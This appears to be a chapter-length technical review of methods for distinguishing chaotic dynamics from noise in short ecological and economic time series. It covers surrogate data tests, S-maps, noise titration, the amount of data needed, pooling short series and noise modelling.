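Among the records that Sugihara and May differenced, the diatom counts are more likely to have this problem than the measles cases. Forecast skill for the diatoms is low even at one week, and independent errors in the weekly counts could account for some of it.

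More recently, *Empirical dynamic modelling and enhanced causal analysis of short-length Culex abundance timeseries* used differenced yearly maximum mosquito counts from seven places in northern Greece, with E = 3. The researchers found no predictability after two years and took this as chaotic behaviour, but differenced noise would give a similar curve. They also tested 1,000 random series with the same autocorrelation, and the one-year forecast skill for the real data was higher than for 97% of these.

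Their evidence from weekly changes at three other sites was weaker. Only one site's series could be forecast one week ahead with more skill than 95% of its random series, and they detected no nonlinearity at one site. They still described all three as chaotic because forecast skill disappeared beyond two weeks. A bounded linear system cannot be chaotic, so failing to find nonlinearity should have counted against that conclusion.

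An analyst can check whether forecast skill keeps falling after the second step, and can also repeat the forecasts on the original, undifferenced series. Another option is to compare the data with random series, if these are made from the differenced data so that they contain the same artificial correlation.

Differencing can help expose noise. Provenzale and colleagues differenced a chaotic series from the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, and obtained nearly the same attractor dimension as before. When they differenced autocorrelated noise that had appeared to have a dimension of about 2.5, the estimate no longer settled at any value. They caution that the rate of change can be hard to estimate from real measurements.

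### Exponential and power-law error growth

Forecast skill falls as the horizon T lengthens under both chaos and autocorrelated noise, so Tsonis and Elsner proposed looking at how the errors grow. Under chaos, small errors grow exponentially, by about the same factor at each step. Tsonis and Elsner compared this with random fractal sequences, a type of autocorrelated noise whose fluctuations have similar patterns on short and long time scales. In these, the error grows as a power of the horizon, T^H, with H between 0 and 1. A random walk, which adds an independent shock at each step, has H = 1/2 because the variances of the shocks add up.

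| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error under chaos with λ = ln 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| Error for a random walk | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |

To apply the test, an analyst calculates the root-mean-square error at each horizon and plots its logarithm twice, once against T and once against the logarithm of T. If the error grows exponentially, the first graph is a straight line with a slope of about λ. If it grows as a power law, the second is a straight line with slope H.

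In theory, exponential and power-law error growth differ greatly, but errors in a bounded system soon stop growing. In the tent map results of Park and colleagues, the error, measured as √(1 − ρ²), doubles between one and two steps. If growth were exponential, the error would grow by a factor of 4 between two and four steps, but it grows by a factor of only 1.65. An analyst with just these three points would choose the power law, although the series is chaotic. Measurement error makes the choice harder because it hides the early growth.

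Many kinds of autocorrelated noise are not fractal either. For the autoregression with coefficient 0.9, the forecast error grows by a factor of 1.34 from one step ahead to two, 1.29 from two to four and 1.20 from four to eight. The error grows roughly as it would for a random walk at first, then levels off. The test can show that this growth is not exponential only if the initial forecast errors are small enough that exponential growth would be visible in a chaotic series of the same length.

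Provenzale and colleagues used a related check that needs no forecasting model. They calculated the average squared change in the series over n steps, which equals the mean squared error of a forecast of no change. This average grew as n² at first for the Lorenz series, then oscillated and levelled off, while for their random series it followed a lower power of n over a long range. After they differenced both series, the curve was almost the same for the Lorenz series but flat for the random series. The check requires measurements frequent enough to trace a smooth path, so it is of little use for monthly case counts.

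### Surrogate data

Analysts can also measure how much forecast accuracy autocorrelation alone can produce by running the same forecasts on random series with the same autocorrelation. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues developed this idea into a formal test in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (1992). The analyst states a null hypothesis, meaning an explanation to be tested, and generates surrogate data that satisfy it. The analyst then calculates the same number, such as a forecast error, for the real series and for every surrogate, and rejects the null hypothesis if the real result would be very unusual among the surrogates. Also in 1992, Kennel and Isabelle proposed comparing the predictability of a series with that of random controls.

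The usual way to make surrogates is phase randomization.

1. Use a Fourier transform to write the series as a sum of waves, x(t) = Σ Aₖ·cos(ωₖt + φₖ). Each wave has a frequency ωₖ, an amplitude Aₖ and a phase φₖ, which fixes where in its cycle it starts.
2. Keep the amplitudes, but replace each phase with a random number between 0 and 2π.
3. Add the waves together again.

The surrogate has the same mean and variance as the real series, and the same variance at each frequency. It therefore has the same autocorrelation, when calculated as though the end of the series joined its beginning. Phase randomization destroys any pattern that depends on how the waves line up, such as the quick rise and slow decline of epidemics.

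The exact null hypothesis is that the series comes from a process

x(t) = a₀ + a₁·x(t−1) + … + a_q·x(t−q) + σ·e(t),

where the coefficients are constant and the shocks e(t) are independent and normally distributed. The autoregression with coefficient 0.9 is one example. Its surrogates have the same falling skill curve, so the analyst would usually not reject the hypothesis. The logistic map at a = 4 has no autocorrelation, so its surrogates are white noise and have no skill at any horizon. The map's skill of 0.89 at short horizons then stands out clearly.

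Theiler and colleagues arranged the possible null hypotheses from simple to general.

| Null hypothesis | How to make the surrogates | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random values | Shuffle the series | The set of values |
| First-order autoregression | Fit the process and simulate it | Mean, variance and one-step correlation |
| Linear process with normal shocks | Randomize the phases | Mean, variance and the whole autocorrelation |
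| The same process, measured on a distorted scale | Randomize the phases and restore the original values | The set of values and, approximately, the autocorrelation |

The last hypothesis matters because very few of the series considered for nonlinear analysis pass even a simple test of normality, according to *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* (1996). Case counts, for example, cannot be negative and have occasional high peaks. To make surrogates for such a series, the analyst first replaces its values with normally distributed random numbers in the same rank order, so that the highest number stands where the highest count stood. The analyst then randomizes the phases of the new series and rearranges the original counts to match the rank order of the result. *Discrimination power of measures for nonlinearity in a time series* reports that this procedure gives an accurate test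 if the distribution is not too far from normal or the autocorrelation is not too strong.

A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 19 surrogates. If the null hypothesis is true, the real series is the same kind of series as its surrogates, so each of the 20 is equally likely to have the smallest forecast error, and the real one has a 1 in 20 chance of having it. A one-sided test suits forecasts because nonlinear structure should make the error smaller. For a quantity that could differ in either direction, such as the asymmetry between rises and falls, the analyst needs 39 surrogates and rejects the null hypothesis if the real series has the smallest or largest value of the 40.

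More surrogates make the test better at detecting real nonlinearity. Theiler and colleagues mostly used a measure that takes less computation. They counted how many of the surrogates' standard deviations, or "sigmas", separate the real value from the surrogates' average. *Surrogate time series* advises against this because many measures of nonlinearity are far from normally distributed, so a three-sigma difference may be more common than a normal distribution would suggest.

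The analyst has to treat every series the same way. Someone who tries 20 combinations of E and τ on the real data must also try all 20 on each surrogate and keep the best. Otherwise the comparison favors the real series, because its result is the best of 20 attempts while each surrogate's comes from only one.

Theiler and colleagues applied the test to several sets of real data. Temperature measurements from a convection experiment differed very strongly from their surrogates, and the estimated dimension of 3.8 suggested low-dimensional chaos. Of two recordings of electrical activity from the same person's brain, one did not differ significantly from its surrogates and the other differed by about eight sigmas. Even in the second recording, the estimated dimension kept increasing with the length of the delay vector, so Theiler and colleagues saw no reason to think that it was low-dimensional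 chaos.

The evidence for nonlinearity in yearly sunspot numbers was strong against ordinary phase-randomized surrogates but weaker against surrogates that kept the original set of values. In the second test, forecast error was only just significant and the dimension was not significant. Much of the apparent nonlinearity could therefore have come from the scale of measurement. A linear magnetic process could still produce a rejection in the second test, because the null hypothesis allows only distortions that can be undone. Sunspot numbers are roughly proportional to the square of a magnetic field, and squaring can't be undone because it loses the sign.

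### Why surrogate tests give false alarms

A rejection means that some part of the null hypothesis is wrong, but not necessarily linearity. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) points out that surrogates come from a process whose properties do not change over time, so a trend or a change in conditions can also cause a rejection. The rise in births that changed the rhythm of measles in London is one such change. One remedy is to keep the trend and randomize only the fast fluctuations, which tests for nonlinearity only on short time scales.

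Strong cycles can also distort the comparison with surrogates. A Fourier transform uses only waves that fit a whole number of times into the record. If a record of 10.5 years contains a steady yearly cycle, no single wave matches it, and the transform represents it mainly with waves that fit 10 and 11 times. These and some smaller waves add up to a steady cycle when they keep their original phases, but randomizing the phases makes the cycle in the surrogate grow and fade over the record. A neighbour forecast then does better on the real series than on its surrogates, even though the real series is a simple sine wave.

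Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1993), in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, found that series correlated with their distant past tend to look nonlinear even when they are linear, both in surrogate tests and in direct comparisons of linear and nonlinear forecasts. For this reason, they were inclined to dismiss their own initial evidence of nonlinearity in one data set from a Santa Fe Institute forecasting competition. The same warning applies to records of seasonal diseases, which have strong yearly cycles.

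Trimming the record to a whole number of cycles reduces the problem. It also avoids a sudden jump between the last value and the first. The Fourier transform treats these two values as neighbours, so it would represent the jump with spurious fast waves. Theiler and colleagues used 287 years of sunspot numbers because that stretch begins and ends at a minimum. For cycles with a known cause, such as day and night, Smith (1992), in *Identification and prediction of low dimensional dynamics*, suggests keeping the phases of the waves that make up the cycle and randomizing the rest. The surrogates then contain the same cycle, so any difference between them and the real series has to come from something else.

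### Linear against nonlinear forecasts

An analyst can also leave the data unchanged, unlike in a surrogate test, and vary the forecasting method to find out whether nonlinear forecasts are more accurate than linear ones. Casdagli did this with local linear forecasts, which fit a linear formula to the k library vectors nearest the target. When k equals the size of the library, every target gets the same formula, so the model is linear. A small k lets the formula differ from one region to another, so the model can follow a curved relation.

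The analyst plots forecast error against k, the number of neighbours used in each forecast. If the error is lowest when k is small, similar states have closely similar futures, as in low-dimensional chaos with little noise. If it is lowest when k covers the whole library, a linear model is the best of those tried. If it is lowest at an intermediate k, this suggests a nonlinear relation with enough noise that averaging over many neighbours improves the forecast. Casdagli used this type of comparison to find that nonlinear models forecast New York measles better than linear ones.

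The S-map replaces the sharp cut-off at k neighbours with gradual weights. It works as follows.

1. Choose E, usually with simplex projection.
2. Measure the distance d from the target's delay vector to every vector in the library, and calculate the average distance d̄.
3. Give each library vector the weight exp(−θd/d̄).
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the later value from the E values in the vector, so that errors on vectors with more weight count for more.
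5. Apply the formula to the target.
6. Repeat for all targets and for several values of θ, and compare the forecast skill.

At θ = 0 every vector has a weight of 1, so the S-map is an ordinary linear autoregression with E past values. As θ increases, distant vectors get less weight.

| Distance from target | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 4 | θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × average | 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
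| 0.5 × average | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Average | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 2 × average | 1 | 0.14 | 0.0003 | less than 0.000001 |

If skill rises as θ increases from zero, the relation between past and future is probably nonlinear. If skill is highest at θ = 0, there is no sign of nonlinearity. Noise may still be hiding it, because at high θ so few vectors have much influence on the forecast that the formula partly fits their errors.

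The best skill over all values of θ can never be lower than the skill at θ = 0, since θ = 0 is one of the values tried. Some improvement will therefore appear by chance even in linear series. To judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, the analyst can also calculate it for surrogates. The mosquito study did this. For its yearly data, the S-map's skill peaked at a θ of about 2.5 and was higher than for 97% of surrogates.

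Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) applied the S-map to fruit fly behavior in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*. They tethered each fly in front of a plain white background and recorded the times between its sudden attempts to turn. Forecast skill was low but rose slightly and consistently with θ. They concluded that the flies' turns came from an unstable nonlinear system in the brain. The improvement supports the conclusion that the system is nonlinear, but does not by itself show that it is unstable.

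### Nonlinear series that are not chaotic

Surrogate tests and S-maps can both reject a linear explanation, but many nonlinear processes are random and not chaotic. Provenzale and colleagues simulated one of them,

dy/dt = 0.5 − y + √(2y)·w(t),

where w(t) is white noise. Without the noise, y would simply settle at 0.5. The noise has a larger effect when y is large, so the series alternates between quiet periods and bursts. This dependence makes the process nonlinear. A good test for nonlinearity should therefore give a positive result, and Provenzale and colleagues conclude that nonlinearity is "certainly not sufficient" to infer low-dimensional deterministic dynamics.

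Phase randomization visibly removed the bursts from this series but hardly changed the estimated dimension. The estimates for ten surrogates averaged 2.65, close to the original estimate of about 2.5. For the Lorenz series, the surrogate estimates did not settle at any value. The outcome of a surrogate test therefore depends on which property the analyst compares. Comparing linear and nonlinear forecasts would not detect the bursts either, because the average pull on y is proportional to y's distance from its mean, so the best forecast of y is linear.

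Other random processes do give nonlinear forecasts an advantage. Suppose each value is 0.8 times the size of the previous one, ignoring its sign, plus a normally distributed shock:

x(t+1) = 0.8·|x(t)| + e(t).

The best one-step forecast is 0.8·|x(t)|, with a skill of 0.63, while the best linear forecast from x(t) has a skill of 0.52. With enough data, an S-map would correctly identify the series as nonlinear. Forecast skill also falls with the horizon, so the process passes a test for chaos that requires falling skill and better nonlinear forecasts. But the process is not chaotic, because two copies that receive the same shocks come at least 20% closer at every step, and λ is ln 0.8 = −0.22.

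Smith therefore treats success against surrogates as necessary but not sufficient evidence of low-dimensional dynamics, because rejecting a hypothesis rules out only that hypothesis. The conclusion is stronger if the surrogates come from the best random model available, since rejecting a poor model proves little. Smith calls the sunspot record "nonlinear by inspection" because the numbers rise faster than they fall and never go below zero. Ordinary phase-randomized surrogates lack these features, so a nonlinear random model of sunspots makes a better comparison. Stone simulated measles outbreaks for the same purpose.

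Maye and colleagues tested several random models this way. The flies' intervals between turns differed from shuffled versions of the same data, so the order of the intervals mattered. They also differed from intervals generated by a chain of random processes, each of which set the rate of the next, even when the links between them were nonlinear. These tests ruled out the models tried, but other random models remained possible.

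### Filtering can hide chaos

Some analysts, particularly in economics, try to remove autocorrelation before they look for nonlinearity. They fit a linear model to the series and keep only the residuals, the differences between the actual values and the linear forecasts. Any structure left in the residuals must be nonlinear.

Theiler and Eubank (1993) showed in *Don't bleach chaotic data* that filtering a series with a linear model can conceal the structure the analyst is looking for. They took 1,024 values from the Hénon map, a two-variable chaotic rule, and filtered them with a linear model that used the previous six values, the number given by standard criteria for choosing the model's length. Nonlinear forecasts had errors about 100 times larger for the filtered series than for the original.

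In theory, a filter that uses a fixed number of past values leaves the attractor's dimension and Lyapunov exponents unchanged. In practice, each filtered value mixes seven successive values, so it no longer clearly indicates the present state. Points that were close together in the original delay space can end up far apart, which leaves fewer useful neighbours in a library of limited size. Theiler and Eubank admit that they have no full theory of why the damage is so great.

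Filtering also weakened tests for nonlinearity. For the sum of four independent Hénon series, five of six measures showed nonlinearity at the three-sigma level in the raw data, but none did after full filtering. Comparing the raw data with surrogates was therefore a better way to allow for autocorrelation than filtering it out.

The warning applies mainly to chaotic series. When Theiler and Eubank filtered a series made from two cycles with unrelated periods, forecasts became slightly better. Light filtering can also help a chaotic series if something has already smoothed it. They simulated this by passing the sum of four Hénon series through

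x(t) = 0.9·x(t−1) + h(t),

where h(t) is the chaotic signal. An instrument that responds slowly has a similar effect on what it measures. A filter using one or two past values made the nonlinearity easier to detect, but the seven recommended by the standard criteria removed all sign of it.

Differencing, which subtracts the previous value from each value, is a light filter of this type. It can reveal chaos beneath a slow drift, as Sugihara and May hoped, but it mainly amplifies the noise in a noisy series that already changes smoothly. To account for linear structure without these risks, an analyst can fit the linear model first and then forecast its residuals from the original past values, not from past residuals.

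### Noise titration

In *Titration of Chaos with Added Noise*, Poon and Barahona (2001) proposed a test that they said could detect chaos in short, noisy records without extensive use of surrogates. The test is named after titration in chemistry, which measures an acid's strength by how much alkali is needed to neutralize it. *Chaotic Signatures of Heart Rate Variability and Its Power Spectrum in Health*, a study of heart rhythms, describes the steps of the test.

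1. Fit a linear model and a polynomial model, which also includes products of past values, and choose the best version of each with a criterion that penalizes extra terms.
2. Test whether the polynomial model fits significantly better, at the 1% level. If it does not, stop.
3. If it does, add white noise to the data and repeat the comparison, increasing the noise until the polynomial model no longer fits significantly better.
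4. Record the amount of noise added at that point, as a percentage of the power of the signal. This is the noise limit.

Poon and Barahona treat a noise limit above zero as a sign of chaos and its size as a relative measure of how strong the chaos is. In their simulations, the noise limit tracked the onset of chaos along all the standard routes by which systems become chaotic.

But the noise limit is above zero whenever the nonlinear model predicts the next value better than the linear one by a margin that remains after a little noise is added. The random process x(t+1) = 0.8·|x(t)| + e(t) meets this condition if the record is long enough, because a polynomial can approximate the absolute value. Titration would then classify the process as chaotic even though its Lyapunov exponent is negative. In 2009, critics tested the method on coloured noise and other non-chaotic signals and found several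 that it could not distinguish from low-dimensional chaos.

Researchers are still looking for a reliable criterion, and *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise* (2026) is one example. For a nonlinear series with dynamic noise, a more direct approach is to fit a model that includes the shocks and estimate λ from its slopes, as Ellner and colleagues did for measles. In the example with the absolute value, the fitted slopes would be close to 0.8 or −0.8 almost everywhere, so the estimate of λ would be negative. Unlike the comparisons between linear and nonlinear forecasts, this approach measures whether small differences grow, but it depends on the fitted model being nearly right.

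## How much data the test needs and how clean it must be

Skill curves, S-maps and surrogate tests depend on finding past states close to the present one. A short record contains few of them, and inaccurate readings make them hard to recognize. Fifty years of quarterly figures give only 200 values, and many ecological records are shorter.

### Distance to the nearest neighbour

For N points in D dimensions, the nearest neighbour is typically about N^(−1/D) of the attractor's width away. Under chaos this distance grows by a factor of exp(λ) at each step, so the neighbour stops being useful after about ln N/(Dλ) steps. The last column of the table assumes λ = ln 2, which means that distances double at each step.

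| Dimension | Distance, 200 points | Distance, 2,000 points | Points needed for a distance of 0.1 | Useful steps, 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 100 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 100,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 10 billion | 0.8 |

In five dimensions, the best match among 200 points differs from the present state by about a third of the attractor's width. Getting matches within a tenth of the width would need 100,000 points, which is 25,000 years of quarterly economic data. In D dimensions, doubling the record extends the useful forecast horizon by only 1/D of a step, which is half a step in two dimensions and a fifth of a step in five.

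Local linear forecasts make better use of the same neighbours. A plain average leaves an error roughly proportional to the neighbours' distance. A linear fit allows for the slope of the rule and leaves only the effect of its curvature, which is proportional to the distance squared. Farmer and Sidorowich gave an error estimate along with their forecasting method, and Casdagli (1989), in *Nonlinear prediction of chaotic time series*, took the subject further. Abarbanel (1995), in *Tools for Analyzing Observed Chaotic Data*, gives separate scaling laws for the two ways of forecasting T steps ahead:

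step-by-step error ∝ N^(−(P+1)/D) · exp(λT),

direct error ∝ N^(−(P+1)/D) · exp((P+1)λT).

P is 0 for averages and 1 for linear fits. The laws describe how errors change with N and T, not their exact size. Setting the unknown constants to 1 gives these errors for 200 points, D = 2 and λ = ln 2, as fractions of the attractor's width:

| Steps ahead | Average | Linear fit, direct | Linear fit, step by step |
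|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 4 | above 1 | above 1 | 0.08 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.64 |

The direct linear forecast starts out much more accurate than the average but fails at the same horizon because its errors grow faster. They grow with the curvature of the T-step rule, which increases by a factor of exp(2λ) per step, while the average's errors grow with the slope, which increases by a factor of exp(λ). In this example, the linear forecast's errors therefore quadruple at each step instead of doubling. An analyst who applied the formula for averages to direct S-map forecasts of clean data would estimate λ at twice its true value.

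Abarbanel's examples used 48,000 values from the Lorenz equations and the same number from an electronic circuit. With that much data, forecast errors grew roughly exponentially over dozens of steps, at a rate close to λ. With only 200 values, there is no comparable stretch of steady error growth.

### The largest dimension a record can reveal

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, set a related limit. An attractor dimension estimated from N points cannot meaningfully exceed about 2·log₁₀ N, or 4.6 for 200 points.

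A short record limits the dimension that can be estimated because it contains too few close pairs of points. The usual estimate needs distances that span at least a factor of ten. A record of 200 points has 19,900 pairs. On an attractor of dimension D, the fraction of pairs closer together than a tenth of the attractor's width is about 10^(−D), which leaves about 20 pairs for D = 3, two for D = 4 and probably none for D = 5. A reported dimension of 4 or 5 from such a record may therefore reflect the record's length and not the system.

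In *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations*, Hong and Hong (1994) proposed a stricter minimum, N > √2·(√27.5)^D. The same counting argument gives this formula if the distances span a factor of 27.5 instead of 10. It requires 39 points for D = 2, 204 for D = 3 and about 5,600 for D = 5.

Forecasting needs neighbours of one particular state, while the dimension estimate can use close pairs anywhere on the attractor. With N points on an attractor of dimension D, about N × 10^(−D) are expected to lie within a tenth of the attractor's width of a given state. This number falls below one when D exceeds log₁₀ N, which is 2.3 for 200 points, half the limit for dimension estimates. Forecasts worsen gradually beyond this point, since a neighbour at 20% of the width still carries some information. But their skill starts lower and soon vanishes as they reach further ahead, so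 the test has less decline to measure.

### How measurement error shortens the curve

Inaccurate readings limit the forecast horizon even when the library is large. If each reading is off by 10% of the attractor's width and λ = ln 2, the forecast is useless after ln(10)/ln 2 = 3.3 steps. The horizon is 4.3 steps with an error of 5% and 2.3 steps with an error of 20%. The analyst then has only two to four values of ρ to judge whether skill is declining and how fast.

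Each of those values is uncertain. With n independent forecasts, the standard error of ρ is about (1 − ρ²)/√n. If half of a 200-value record serves as the library, about 100 forecasts remain, and a ρ of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.06. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 between two horizons is only about as large as the combined standard error of the two figures, if their errors are independent. A fall of 0.2 would be reasonably clear with 100 forecasts, but with 20 it could be due to chance.

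A longer record reduces this sampling error but eventually stops extending the forecast horizon. With 10% measurement error, neighbours are closer together than the measurement error once N exceeds 10^D, or 100 points in two dimensions and 1,000 in three. Beyond that, more accurate measurements help more than additional ones of the same quality, unless the analyst averages out the errors using the extra data.

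More frequent measurements can help too. If λ is ln 2 per month, it is half that per fortnight, and 10% errors then leave 6.6 usable steps instead of 3.3. The steps cover the same length of time but show the decline in more detail. This is possible with laboratory cultures and hospital monitors, but not with a population that breeds once a year or a historical record that is already complete.

Using too many horizons can mislead as much as using too few. The lecture notes *Noise, nonlinearity, and model-free prediction* (2018) follow pairs of logistic-map trajectories that start within 0.01 of each other, with a = 3.95. The average distance between paired trajectories stops growing after about nine steps. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first nine distances gives λ = 0.63, while a line fitted to all 50 gives 0.04. Averaging the logarithm of the map's slope along a trajectory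 gives 0.51.

### Systems with many variables

The distances in the first table may explain why May's coupled logistic maps came to look random. If each map adds about one dimension, 200 points give neighbours within 0.5% of the width for one map, 27% for four and 59% for ten. A neighbour 59% of the width away is little better than a state chosen at random.

Unmeasured variables can have a similar effect. The 2018 lecture notes show 200 generations from a model of two species in which each species' growth depends on both populations. The model contains no randomness, but a graph of one species' next population against its present one shows points scattered around a curve, as random shocks would produce. The scatter disappears when the second species' population is plotted on another axis. In a record of this length, a delay vector can take the place of one missing species but not of ten,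 because the library would be too sparse.

In practice, the test is for low-dimensional chaos, not determinism in general. The random numbers in a computer simulation also come from a deterministic rule, but its dimension is so high that any of these tests should treat the output as noise. But May points out that some high-dimensional chaos can be described equally well as low-dimensional chaos plus autocorrelated noise. A few variables may account for most of a population's fluctuations while many others add small disturbances, and whether the analyst calls those disturbances noise depends on how much data there is to resolve them.

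### When the rule changes during the record

A longer record helps only if the system follows the same rule throughout. Over fifty years, an economy's tax laws and industries change, and so do a fishery's boats. Even if an old pattern closely matches the present one, it may have led to something that would not happen now.

Swapping the library and test halves can reveal such a change. Suppose a population follows the logistic map with a = 3.6 in the first half and a = 4 in the second, both of which give chaos. The population stays between 0.324 and 0.9 in the first half, but ranges from 0 to 1 in the second and spends 59% of its time outside the earlier range. A library from the first half has no good matches for those outside values. With E = 1 and a large noise-free library, simplex projection from the first half to the second would have a one-step skill (ρ) of only about 0.55. In the opposite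 direction, ρ would be close to 1 because the library covers every state.

The large difference between the two directions would show that the halves differ. But ρ is high in the second comparison even though every forecast is 11% too large (4/3.6 = 1.11), because errors of scale don't affect correlation. The analyst should therefore compare RMSE as well.

Similar skill in both directions, as in the measles records, does not rule out every change. If conditions shifted for ten years in the middle of the record and then returned, both halves would include both sets of conditions and might forecast each other equally well. With 200 values, each direction has only about 100 library points, so a moderate difference in skill could be due to chance. Another check is to use only the most recent part of the past as the library. A smaller library normally lowers skill, so an improvement would suggest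 that the older patterns no longer apply.

### How tests performed on simulated series

Because nobody knows the true rule behind most real records, researchers have used simulated ones to measure how reliable the tests are. *On the Use of Descriptive Measures for Chaos in Economic Time Series* (Kaashoek and van Dijk, 1990) estimated λ from series of 200 values by following neighbouring stretches as they separated. Each estimate was divided by ln 2, so the correct result for the logistic map at a = 4 is 1. The estimates for the map were 0.98 with E = 1 and 0.97 with E = 3. White noise gave 5.08 and 0.71, so a positive estimate alone was not evidence of chaos.

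They then mixed chaos with a linear process,

x(t) = 0.95·x(t−1) + shock,

where the shocks came either from the logistic map or from a random number generator. With E = 3, the estimate was 0.46 for chaotic shocks and 0.47 for random ones. Autocorrelation had made the two cases indistinguishable. Removing it with a regression on the previous value restored the contrast, which showed most clearly in the estimated dimension. With E = 10, that was 0.78 for the chaotic series and 6.04 for the random one. The filter did no damage here because it had the same form as the linear process in the simulation and recovered the original shocks. An analyst of real data cannot count on such a match, and longer filters can destroy evidence of chaos.

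Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1997), in *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition Among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos*, compared five tests on the same data. They simulated five processes and drew a series of 380 values and another of 2,000 from each. Many of these researchers had already applied the tests to measures of the money supply in *Robustness of nonlinearity and chaos tests to measurement error, inference method* (1995), where the results varied with the test, the sample size and how the data were combined.

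- The logistic map at a = 3.57, without noise, was the only chaotic process.
- An ARCH process and a GARCH process produced random values whose spread depends on the size of earlier values. Economists use both to describe calm and turbulent periods in markets.
- A nonlinear moving average added to each random shock a multiple of the product of the two before it.
- An ARMA process, which combines past values and past shocks linearly, was the only linear one.

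Experts ran four of the tests without knowing how the organizers had generated the data, or even that the ten series came from only five processes. One of the organizers, who did know, ran the fifth test, BDS, with a standard program. The five tests did not include the Sugihara–May procedure.

| Test | Hypothesis under test | 380 values | 2,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinich bispectrum | No nonlinear relation among three values at a time | Missed the logistic map and the nonlinear moving average | Missed the logistic map; unclear on the nonlinear moving average |
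| BDS | No structure left after removing a linear model | Right on the logistic map and ARMA; unclear on the other three | All correct |
| NEGM | Chaos, from the sign of λ | All correct | All correct |
| White | The best forecast is linear in past values | Missed the nonlinear moving average | Wrongly rejected ARMA |
| Kaplan | Linearity | All correct | All correct |

Kaplan's test is the one most similar to Sugihara and May's. It measures how far apart the next values are when two delay vectors are almost identical, and compares the result with those from 20 linear surrogates. For the logistic map with 380 values and E = 1, the result was 0.004, while the lowest surrogate result was 0.097. For an ARMA series, it was 3.71, slightly above the surrog

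 average of 3.63. The test detects nonlinearity but cannot establish chaos.

Only NEGM, named after Nychka, Ellner, Gallant and McCaffrey, tested for chaos directly. It fits a neural network that predicts each value from earlier ones and calculates λ from the slopes of the fitted function. It got all ten series right, one for each process and length, but a test that is right 80% of the time would do the same in about 11% of such competitions. The estimates of λ were close together, at 0.017 and 0.013 for the chaotic series and −0.054 and −0.038 for ARMA, and the method gave no standard errors.

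The logistic map at a = 3.57 is an unusual example of chaos because it lies just past the point where chaos begins. With λ around 0.015, a 1% error would take roughly 300 steps to grow to the size of the attractor. The population also visits a set of narrow bands in a fixed order, so forecasts stay accurate even after the position within a band has become unpredictable. Sugihara and May's test would almost certainly have produced a flat correlation curve close to 1, suggesting a regular cycle.

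Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the competition should also have included a noisy chaotic series and a process of higher dimension. Computing time limited the number of cases, because one test took months to run on the large samples on a workstation. The competition shows that some tests can recognize clean, one-dimensional chaos in 380 values, but it provides no evidence about chaos mixed with noise, which is the usual question for economic and ecological records.

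### Pooling short series

A sparse library can be filled out with data from similar systems. Hsieh, Anderson and Sugihara (2008), in *Extending Nonlinear Analysis to Short Ecological Time Series*, call their version "dewdrop regression" because each short series adds a few points to the attractor, like drops of dew that reveal a spider's web. They take the changes in each series, rescale them, join the series end to end and discard any delay vector that crosses a join. Thirty counts of one species give 29 changes and, with E = 4, 25 vectors whose next value is known, so five species with thirty counts each give 125.

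They tested the idea on a simulated community of five competing species with chaotic dynamics and random shocks. With 1,000 values of one species, forecasts were best at E = 4 and nonlinear forecasts clearly beat linear ones. With only 30 values, half for the library and half for testing, neither result was clear. Adding 30 values from each of the other four species to the library made both results clear again. As they shortened the series, the advantage of nonlinear forecasts lost statistical significance at around 20 values per species.

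The researchers then pooled yearly counts of fish larvae for 23 groups of coastal fish off California. The survey ran from 1951 to 2002 with a gap of about 16 years. Forecasting each group separately gave an average skill of about 0.10, while forecasting from the pooled data gave 0.60. Linear forecasts of the pooled data reached 0.54, so most of that gain did not depend on nonlinearity. When the researchers added species from the open ocean, nonlinear forecasts were no longer significantly better than linear ones.

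Pooling dissimilar series can create false evidence of nonlinearity. Hsieh and colleagues joined 15 linear autoregressions with 15 noisy sine waves, each 30 values long. Nonlinear forecasts did significantly better than linear ones, although no series followed a nonlinear rule. An S-map can forecast sine waves mainly from other sine waves, while a linear model has to use one formula for both groups. To detect the problem, the researchers grouped similar series and used one group to forecast the other. For the artificial mixture, forecast skill fell to −0.09, and the apparent nonlinearity disappeared.

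Shared conditions can also make forecasts look more accurate than they should. If warm water reduced many fish species in 1983, a library containing the other species' counts for that year already includes the event, which can improve a forecast for 1983. Removing the target year from every species' library would prevent this. Shared shocks also mean that 23 species provide less information than 23 independent records.

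Pooling even independent series brings neighbours closer only slowly. Pooling 23 of them divides the typical distance between neighbours by 23^(1/D), where D is the dimension. This factor is 4.8 in two dimensions but 2.2 in four. Pooling is most useful when a low-dimensional system has been measured many times for short periods, as in replicate laboratory cultures.

### Modelling the noise

Another remedy is to fit a model with an explicit random term. Nychka, Ellner and colleagues (1992), in *Finding Chaos in Noisy Systems*, developed the NEGM method for biological and economic records, after noting that most earlier methods assumed thousands of observations from controlled physical experiments. Their model is

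x(t) = f(x(t−τ), …, x(t−dτ)) + e(t),

where f is an unknown smooth function of d past values and e(t) is a random shock. As in the reanalysis of measles, the random term keeps the effect of shocks from counting as chaos. The method worked well in simulations with small shocks, but the researchers warn that chaos may be difficult to find when the random part is large.

The term e(t) represents dynamic noise, not measurement error. A fuller model would estimate the true state at each time as well as the rule. It would then have more unknowns than readings, so the analyst would have to supply more information, such as the size of the measurement error.

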